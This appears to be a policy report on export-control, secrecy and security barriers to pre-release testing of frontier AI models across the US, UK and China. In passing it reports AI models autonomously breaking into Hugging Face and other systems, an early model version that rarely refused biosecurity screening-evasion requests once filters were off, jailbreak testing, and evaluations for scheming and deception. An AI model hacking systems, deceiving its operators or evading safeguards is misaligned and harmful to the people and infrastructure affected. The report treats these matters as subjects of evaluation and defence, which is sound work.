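# Legal and Security Barriers to Testing Another Country's AI Models Before Release

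## What pre-deployment access is and who has it now

Pre-deployment access is permission for someone outside an AI developer to test a model before its release. The models tested this way are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which a handful of companies build, mostly in the United States and China. These companies test their own models, and several also let a government institute or an independent organisation check what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. These outside evaluators look above all for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, and for signs that a model deceives the people who run it.

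Nearly all publicly documented testing happens within one country or between close allies. An evaluator seeking access to a rival country's unreleased model faces export controls, data and secrecy laws, and the developer's fear of losing its work. These barriers are highest between the United States and China.

### The weeks before a release

Usually the developer gives the evaluator an account on a nearly finished version of the model. The evaluator runs a prepared set of tests and reports back while the developer can still make changes. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gives the dates of one such test. SecureBio got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent its first findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released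 the model publicly on 17 November.

The first findings included a weakness in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. A model like this has two layers of protection: training that teaches the model itself to refuse, and separate filters, called classifiers, that screen prompts and answers. With the filters off, earlier models had still refused requests in SecureBio's test of "screening evasion" (roughly, getting dangerous genetic material past the checks that suppliers run on orders), but this version rarely did. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI sent a new version that refused every request. Customers would probably not have noticed the difference, because every version with full protection had refused throughout, but the early version would rarely have refused anyone who got around the filters.

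The same discovery is less useful after release. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can still patch it but can't undo what happened in the meantime, and one that has published the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can't recall them. Before release, a developer can still decide not to release the model, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it halted GPT-6.1 Astra over safety, as reported by Young (2026) in *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety*. OpenAI based that decision on its own tests, so the case shows that a late finding can stop a launch, but not that an outside tester has yet stopped one.

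Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model before release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. SecureBio had three working weeks, which is longer but still less than the code's 20 days. Starting earlier would allow more time, but developers keep changing a model until launch, so the results may apply to a version that nobody ever uses.

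Some evaluators think the last few weeks before release are too late to start testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident that year in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

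### Levels of access

What a test can find depends on what the developer lets the evaluator access. Charnock and colleagues divide access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how outsiders might audit AI companies, uses the same three categories, with each including the one before, and adds "outside-the-box" access to things other than the model.

An evaluator with black-box access sends prompts to a model and reads its answers, normally through an API, the interface that lets outside software use a model on the developer's servers. This is enough to ask the model a few hundred questions about laboratory work and compare its score with that of trained biologists. It also allows the evaluator to try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals.

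Even at this level of access, the developer controls how the model is configured, and the most important setting turns off its safeguards. When a model refuses a task, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the ability, which they need to know to measure how dangerous it is. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute tested the two OpenAI models, with cyber safeguards disabled, on a simulated company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Both models solved it. The results indicate what a determined attacker might achieve if the safeguards failed, and the institute warns that they do not describe the models as the public uses them.

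Pre-deployment access can also include the model's full reasoning. Current models can write out intermediate steps before answering, but customers often see only a summary of them. If a model fails a hacking task, the full text may show whether it failed to find a solution or found one and held back, which testers would need to report very differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document issued with that model, includes the British institute's evaluation of "monitorability", meaning how well someone watching a model can catch it misbehaving.

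Fine-tuning access lets the evaluator train the model a little more on data it chooses. In one such test, the evaluator trains the model on examples of answering hazardous questions, then measures how much ability this reveals. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning as grey-box access and think it gives a more reliable upper bound on a model's abilities than prompting does.

The same class includes log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. These are useful for measuring rare behaviour. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only send prompts needs to send about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can estimate the chance of that answer directly.

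White-box access lets an evaluator examine and alter the model's internal computations. For instance, the evaluator can build a detector that reads the model's internal activity and flags moments when the model seems to treat its own statement as false, or change that activity to see whether hidden behaviour comes out. The developer does not have to hand over a copy of the weights for any of this. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can do such work through an API, with the weights still on the developer's servers, or on the developer's premises. This matters a great deal for a foreign tester, who can study the model without possessing it.

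Access can also include information about the model, such as records of the training data, the developer's own test results, and the design of the safeguards. This information lets an evaluator check the company's claims in addition to taking new measurements. The most limited form is a yes-or-no statement from the developer. For example, OpenAI once assured METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

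METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This was a review of the company's work, not a test of a model awaiting release. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. An outside reviewer with extensive access may therefore still be unable to show readers why they should believe its conclusions.

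Evaluators often get only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and anything deeper depends on the developer's discretion. The European code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose interpreting this as three levels: black-box access with minimal information for minor updates, grey-box access with substantial information for large jumps in ability, and white-box access with comprehensive information when a model fundamentally changes the situation or the release decision depends on the evaluation's result. No regulator has adopted this interpretation.

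### Who tests American models

The American government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI works by agreement with developers, and it announced its latest agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI and the developers had renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan.

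The agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. Developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other parts of government may take part in the testing, which can be done in classified settings. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, but NIST does not report how many took place before release.

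Much about CAISI's position has since changed. The White House addressed the testing of frontier models in a June 2026 executive order and finalised a voluntary testing framework in August, but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. In November, PBS News carried an Associated Press story, *AP sources* (2026), that a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The story gives the centre a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

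Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the clearest case of a foreign government body with early access to American models, and it has tested models jointly with its American counterpart. But at some point before October 2026, the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October *Telegraph* report that the administration had dropped the request. If a close ally can lose early access because of a request, with no change in the law, a Chinese institute would need much more than a developer's goodwill.

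Independent organisations get access by private arrangement with each company. METR measures how much work AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people in charge of it. Both now have staff working inside a developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names them as assessors, along with Transluce and Goodfire, two smaller research groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining models during training, evaluation and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests.

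Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) did not think the company had delivered it. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Still, these are probably the widest permissions the company has given any outsider, and they went to organisations it already knew.

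### China's filing before launch

China makes checks mandatory for some generative AI services. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, govern services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file their algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, through its local offices.

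According to MLex (2025), the Cyberspace Administration had registered 439 generative AI services by 30 June 2025, 93 of them in the preceding three months. It added 48 more in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

Scholars disagree about whether the procedure amounts to registration or licensing, and ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* presents both views. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who see many firms merely registering their assessments with local offices, without needing a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan concludes that regulators in practice came to treat registration more like licensing. On either reading, the procedure differs from CAISI's work in what it examines. Zou's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and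 large language models* explains that the measures deal with public-facing services and particularly with the safety and security of content, so a chatbot could pass a content review without anyone having measured how well it finds flaws in software.

The duty also applies to the service, not the model, so it does not cover a model that a Chinese company keeps in its laboratory. It does not cover the leading American models either, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer them to the public in mainland China.

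China has bodies that work on dangerous AI abilities. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, publishes risk evaluations of leading models. It also builds its own models, and an American developer would certainly notice this. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in early 2025, presents itself abroad as the counterpart of the British and American institutes, though it is more a network of existing institutions, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, than a laboratory. The 2023 measures put the Cyberspace Administration in charge of the filing system and give none of these three bodies a formal role in it.

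As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a Chinese institute testing an unreleased American model, or of an American body testing an unreleased Chinese one. Such tests may have happened without being disclosed, because governments and companies can keep them confidential. NIST, for example, says that CAISI has evaluated unreleased models but doesn't name them. The known tests between the two countries took place after the models were released. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek used weights that anyone could download, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has run its risk tests on American models already available to paying customers.

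## The American government's view: its own testers go first

The American government wants its own agencies to test the most capable American models before anyone abroad does, mainly for computer security. A new model may find unknown flaws in the software that runs American hospitals, banks and military networks. If American agencies test the model first, they can get those flaws repaired before a hostile intelligence service can find them and use them to break in. On this reasoning, a head start of a few weeks is valuable, and letting even a friendly foreign institute test the model during those weeks is a risk, because more people would know about the flaws before anyone has repaired them.

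The administration came to this view in 2026, after a year of deregulation. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans* traces the change to Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from public release over cybersecurity concerns. The National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence agency, was already using it. By May, officials wanted to understand what new models meant for security before they reached the market, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). They had more reason to worry that summer, when OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic then confirmed three break-ins by its own models, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

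### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on testing on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order would hurt American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The original proposal gave the government 90 days with a new model. The order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, allows up to 30 days.

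Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring a model's advanced cyber abilities. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models exceed it, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, CISA and others from the Department of War. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has a consulting role in designing the system, but the order does not name it among those the director consults about a particular model.

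A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly gives agencies no authority to require a licence or advance clearance for a new model.

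The order also gives agencies a way to act on what they learn from testing. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure to confirm software flaws and coordinate the distribution of repairs. If a preview turned up a flaw in a water company's software, the clearinghouse could get a repair to the company before more people had access to the model.

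Press accounts, including Forlini's, usually say the 30 days end with a model's public release. Under the order's text, they end with its release to trusted partners, which may come earlier. A foreign institute could at best be one of those partners under the order, so it would have to wait until the American agencies had taken their turn. Nothing in the order excludes foreign partners, but the partners' stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, which fits an American bank or power company better than a testing institute in London.

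The threshold is also based only on cyber abilities. It would not cover a model unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking, so the order gives no reason to keep foreign testers away from such a model. But the most capable models tend to be good at both, and a tester given an account for biology tests can also use it to generate hacking code unless the developer blocks that.

### The August framework

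On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework required by the order had been ready by the deadline, but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to review the framework. CBS News found it still unpublished on 10 September.

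The order classifies only the testing process and the threshold, not the framework. When Axios asked about this, the official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Allied governments were among those waiting to read the framework, because it should name the trusted partners or at least explain who can become one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the United States could not regulate such an important technology with rules that were both secret and voluntary. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies that had not been briefed would have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read.

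*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the framework, that it would not apply to open-weight models. It would therefore cover closed models from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the open-weight models for which Chinese developers are best known.

The government's dealings with companies were already less voluntary than the order suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before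 its launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the partners in their early-access programmes. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources dispute that. If they are right, a developer would need the government's approval to give a foreign institute early access through such a programme.

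The secrecy also limits what other governments can learn from American tests. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. But under the June order, the process for measuring cyber abilities is classified, and agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". An ally waiting for access therefore can't count on reading the American findings in the meantime.

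### How Britain lost early access and got it back

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. It relies on developers' goodwill, and changing that would take new legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. For almost three years this worked well, and the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

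According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in the first days of September 2026 without giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. Anthropic had built the model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, two of the areas where government testers most want to know what a model can do. Only a set of American organisations received it, and Anthropic said it was working with the American government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Asked about the omission, Britain's Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

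That same week, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as "critical" for cyber ability. So a model's danger can't fully explain which models Britain was shown. American agencies may have finished testing Astra but not Mythos 5.1, or the two companies may have interpreted the government's wishes differently.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

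A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons for going first. The United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the models went to partners, and it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The first reason applies only until the agencies have done their work, but the second has no time limit and could justify keeping a model from foreigners for as long as the government likes.

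The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not had access to Anthropic's model. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had changed its mind after private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and that the institute would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) sets out these details. Reuters asked Trump's representatives and the two companies about the report and got no immediate reply, according to The Straits Times.

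Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access came back after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the real gap was probably longer. Butcher writes that the White House's instruction led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, which would date the instruction to early September at the latest. The institute would then have gone without that model for more than five weeks.

Some access has certainly resumed, because the institute could hardly have tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off without OpenAI's help. It is less clear what Anthropic has shared since October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer count on early access and should build up other work, such as helping private British testing firms grow.

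Foreign testers might get a second route through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September. Six of the companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A foreign firm could examine an American developer with Washington's consent if the companies may choose auditors from abroad. If auditors have to be American, the accord will only put more testers ahead of foreign ones.

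### Secret criteria and a wider circle

The fullest criticism of the American approach is *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. It came out in June, before the British episode. Hurel accepts that powerful models deserve attention from security agencies and that governments may ask to see them early, but she objects to "securitisation", a term from security studies for treating an issue as so urgent that a small circle can decide it outside normal political debate. Under the June order, the American government sees a model before any other country does, on criteria that nobody outside can read.

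She compares this with the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand access to models and evaluate them. The AI Act sets out those powers in two published articles, so a company can read what the office may ask for and on what grounds. With the American order, even basic points are open. Hurel asks whether a cyber review really needs 30 days or whether that was just the number the two sides could agree on, and whether agencies may look only at hacking or at everything. (The European example has its own weakness. Hurel notes that developers are reluctant to let the AI Office in, because it is also their regulator.)

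Hurel also worries about how excluded countries will respond. The June directive showed that foreign customers, including allies, can lose access to an American model overnight. She expects governments to build their own models or rely more on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. She cites Singapore's national programme, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If she is right, a policy meant to protect an American lead would help spread models from America's competitors.

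Some American critics share the complaint about secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Published criteria would at least let foreign institutes see whether they qualified and what they would have to change.

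Defenders of the policy can answer that a public threshold would let a developer train a model to score just below it, and would show a hostile government which abilities worry the Americans most. They can also say that every additional tester adds people who could leak or misuse a model. Outside testers often work with the safeguards off, so a stolen password to a tester's account could be far more useful to a criminal than an ordinary customer's.

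This second argument is fair, but it may not justify much delay for a close ally. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the British institute's chief scientist, told the *Guardian* in October that the AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, the companies are the biggest weak point, and keeping a model from a few dozen British officials for a month does not fix that. Those officials might also find flaws the Americans had missed in software that both countries use. The secrecy argument is harder to dismiss, but it covers only the tests and the threshold. The government could publish the rules for becoming a partner without revealing either.

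### What this means for a Chinese tester

For Britain, the security argument supports a delay while American agencies test the model and get the flaws it reveals repaired. For a Chinese institute, it supports something closer to a ban, because Washington sees the Chinese state as one of the attackers that the repairs are meant to keep out. Suppose a Chinese tester learned that an unreleased model could break into a common type of office router. Even if American agencies had found the same flaw a month earlier and had the manufacturer issue a repair, many offices would not have installed it yet. The tester's report would then be useful to Chinese hackers, whatever the tester intended.

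Timing is a problem even without the suspicion. If a developer finished a model on 1 October 2026 and American agencies used their full 30 days, a foreign institute could start on Monday 2 November. If it took the 20 business days that the European code treats as appropriate, it would finish on 27 November. The developer would have to hold a finished model for eight weeks, which is a lot to ask when SecureBio got three weeks. A developer unwilling to wait would have to let foreign testers work alongside the Americans, which the White House objected to in September, or have them test after the launch.

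A foreign government would learn much less about how to attack American networks from testing whether a model lies to its operators, or refuses to help with a biological weapon, than from testing whether it can hack. The officials' stated concern for American systems would therefore allow the first two kinds of test, provided that the developer could prevent the account from being used for anything else. But their other reason, that the companies are American, would still rule those tests out.

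Britain got its access back because it had a minister whom the White House would listen to. China would have to raise the matter in talks between the two governments, and it would be asking for something it has never had. Still, the British case shows that the White House can change its position within weeks, without a vote in Congress. It could therefore make an exception for a particular Chinese test, but it could also withdraw it just as fast, possibly halfway through the test.

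## The Chinese government's view: the state must approve the export of frontier models

An American or British institute that wants to test an unreleased Chinese model may need the Chinese government's permission as well as the developer's. The government treats a frontier model as a technology, like a process for making solar cells, and wants to decide which technologies leave the country. In October 2026 it published draft rules that would require a developer to get a state licence before giving one of the most capable closed models to anyone abroad. The draft would still let foreigners use those models over the internet. Under the rules as written, a foreign institute's chances of testing a model would therefore depend mostly on whether it needs a copy of the model or only internet access.

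### Beijing's reasons

The Ministry of Commerce gave its reasons in answers to reporters, published as CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Its main example of a dangerous technology was one that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code. The ministry said that attackers could use it against infrastructure, military and government systems, and that it could harm China and the rest of the world if non-state groups obtained it.

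American officials gave much the same reason for wanting to test models first. The American order of June gives agencies early access to a model, while the Chinese draft limits what a developer may send abroad. The announcement introducing the draft does not provide for any testing.

Beijing also fears losing technology that Chinese engineers developed. Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives the example of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the state planning agency's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase, and in August Manus said it had called off the deal. The government had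 to undo a sale that the companies had already agreed to. With a list of controlled technologies, it could step in earlier, and companies would know in advance what they may not sell.

A company that exports a model may also be exporting sensitive records, because a model trained on such records can sometimes reproduce parts of them.

Finally, the ministry says that the revision is routine, targets no country, and only does what other large economies already do. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, argues in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that the Chinese draft sets technical thresholds, whereas the American "diffusion framework" of January 2025 sorted countries by how far Washington trusted them. (The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding that framework.) The contrast is fair with regard to the thresholds, but a tester's country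 would still matter, because the ministry also promises easier treatment for exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed, when the exports serve training, technology sharing or joint rule-making.

The same commentary contains an argument that favours foreign testing. It argues that training a top model takes tens of thousands of chips but checking one for dangers takes far less, so many research institutes and governments could do it, not only the leaders in AI. It adds that published weights make this possible at low cost. This is the closest the official case comes to welcoming outside evaluators, but it concerns models that anyone can already download, so it doesn't help an institute that wants to find faults before release.

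### From the summer talks to the October draft

Officials had considered much stricter rules. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report from 21 July 2026 that regulators led by the commerce ministry were consulting three leading Chinese developers, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, on tighter controls. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the private talks had been under way since June and covered foreign access to both open and closed models. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Officials had not yet decided anything, and the only written proposal was an unofficial one from a roundtable of legal scholars.

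Keeping the best models in China would have prevented any foreign testing before release and most of it afterwards. It would also have hurt the Chinese companies, which win foreign users largely by publishing their weights. The Trivium China Podcast described the Chinese government as trying to keep its models competitive while limiting the security risk, just as Washington was moving to restrict the use of Chinese models in the United States.

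The October draft is milder than the strictest option, and the companies may have influenced that. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the Dacheng firm in Beijing who took part in the discussions, told Yuyuan Tantian that officials kept adjusting the criteria for AI as the industry developed, and that the published version reflects many of the companies' requests. Yuyuan Tantian is an account close to the government, but the draft's long list of exceptions supports what the lawyers said.

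### How the export catalogue works

The draft would amend the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the commerce and science ministries have revised several times since 2001. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence to export restricted ones, and can export anything unlisted without a licence. In August 2020, the ministries added technology for personalised recommendations to the restricted class while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app, TikTok. This gave the Chinese government a say in the sale.

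China's regulations on technology trade define "export" broadly, as moving technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. An unpaid test could count as cooperation, so a developer wouldn't necessarily avoid the rules by giving a foreign institute the weights for free.

Official review for an ordinary licence can also take nine weeks, three times as long as SecureBio had for its whole test of GPT-6.2 Astra. Under the same regulations, the commerce ministry has 30 working days to consider an application together with the science ministry. The company may negotiate in substance and sign a contract only after the commerce ministry agrees in principle. The ministry then has 15 working days to decide on the licence. A developer would therefore have to apply long before its model was nearly finished.

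The ministries published the proposed amendment on 16 October 2026 in Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. It would prohibit the export of 14, including technology for AI-driven malware, and restrict the export of the other 26, including technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities.

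The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December 2026, so the new classes and thresholds remain proposals, though a later announcement may have changed them. The ministries proposed the previous revision, which covered gallium extraction and battery cathode materials, on 2 January 2025 and put it into effect that July, after the consultation described in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. At that pace, the AI rules would take effect around the end of April 2027.

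### Which models the draft would cover

Under the draft, a large model falls into the restricted class if it meets any one of three conditions, which both Rong and Yuyuan Tantian report:

- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The restriction applies to the model's core technology. This reportedly means its weights, key checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code and architecture (the design of the network).

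Chinese developers will probably reach the parameter threshold before the threshold for training operations, because many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token (a short piece of a word). By a common rule of thumb, the number of training operations is six times the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them at a time and trains on 40 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train. That is about an eighth of the training threshold, yet the model meets the parameter threshold.

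Rong applies the conditions to existing models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but qualifies because it ranks in the world's top ten. In practice, the rules would mainly affect ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. The other three have open versions, and the draft exempts technology that is already public.

The ranking condition is hard to apply to an unreleased model. Neither Rong nor Yuyuan Tantian names the ranking that would count, and public rankings don't include unreleased models. The developer would have to guess the model's rank from internal scores, and that rank could change if a competitor released a better model soon afterward.

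Agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools, have separate thresholds. According to Rong, one is the ability to break a job into at least 20 linked steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the work and 90% success on the steps. Others are the ability to run at least 60 agents together or to choose correctly among at least 200 outside tools. An agent that reaches the high-performance level moves from the restricted class to the prohibited one if its developer made it specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. These thresholds matter for testing because evaluators usually give a model tools before measuring how well it can hack or work alone. A developer that supplies its own agent software for this purpose may be exporting a second controlled technology.

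### Core data and important data

The draft also classifies models by their training data, regardless of size. China's 2021 Data Security Law creates two protected classes of data. *Core data* bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. *Important data* is a wider class. The network data regulations that took effect in 2025 define it as data on specific fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused.

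The draft would prohibit the export of a model that a company trains on core data and then offers as a service. A model trained on important data would fall in the restricted class. Yuyuan Tantian says the number of parameters makes no difference. A small model for planning hospital supplies could therefore need a licence because its training set includes health records, while a much larger chatbot trained on public web pages would not.

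An outside tester cannot easily tell which class a model belongs to, since developers seldom fully disclose their training data. The developer may not be sure either, because a modern training set contains trillions of tokens from many sources. A company in doubt has good reason to refuse a foreign request, because if it guesses wrong, it may export something that no licence could cover.

### What stays outside the controls

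According to the ministry, a company exports restricted technology when it moves that technology from inside China to outside, for example by installing a restricted model on computers abroad. Letting foreigners use such a model through an API, an app, a web page or online software does not export its technology, and neither does putting a lightweight version on users' own devices. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) describes this as the difference between using a model and transferring it.

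This helps foreign evaluators, because most outside testing already takes place through an API. (Whether American law treats a foreigner's query as an export is much more disputed.) But the ministry mentioned only restricted models in its answer. It did not say whether a company could offer foreigners API access to a model trained on core data, and a cautious developer would not assume that it could.

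Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. New open releases would need a licence, but the ministry would grant it automatically, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The ministry says exporters could in most cases go ahead as soon as they file. The same process would cover joint research that uses foreign resources, work on international standards, and computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad.

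These exceptions can make it easier to publish a model's weights to the whole world than to lend them to one foreign institute for testing first. Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a very large model on 1 March. An automatic licence would let it do so. But to lend the same weights to a foreign institute on 1 February, so that the institute could look for dangers before release, the developer would need an ordinary licence unless the loan fitted one of the exceptions. This makes little sense on security grounds, since sharing the weights with one institute under contract is less risky than sharing them with everyone who has an internet connection. The draft favours open release because Beijing wants Chinese models to spread, and nobody seems to have considered safety testing separately.

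A developer could try to describe the test as joint research. The test might well qualify if both sides design the experiments and publish together, but the ministry has not said so. The claim would be weaker if the institute only wanted to inspect the model.

### The registration duty already in force

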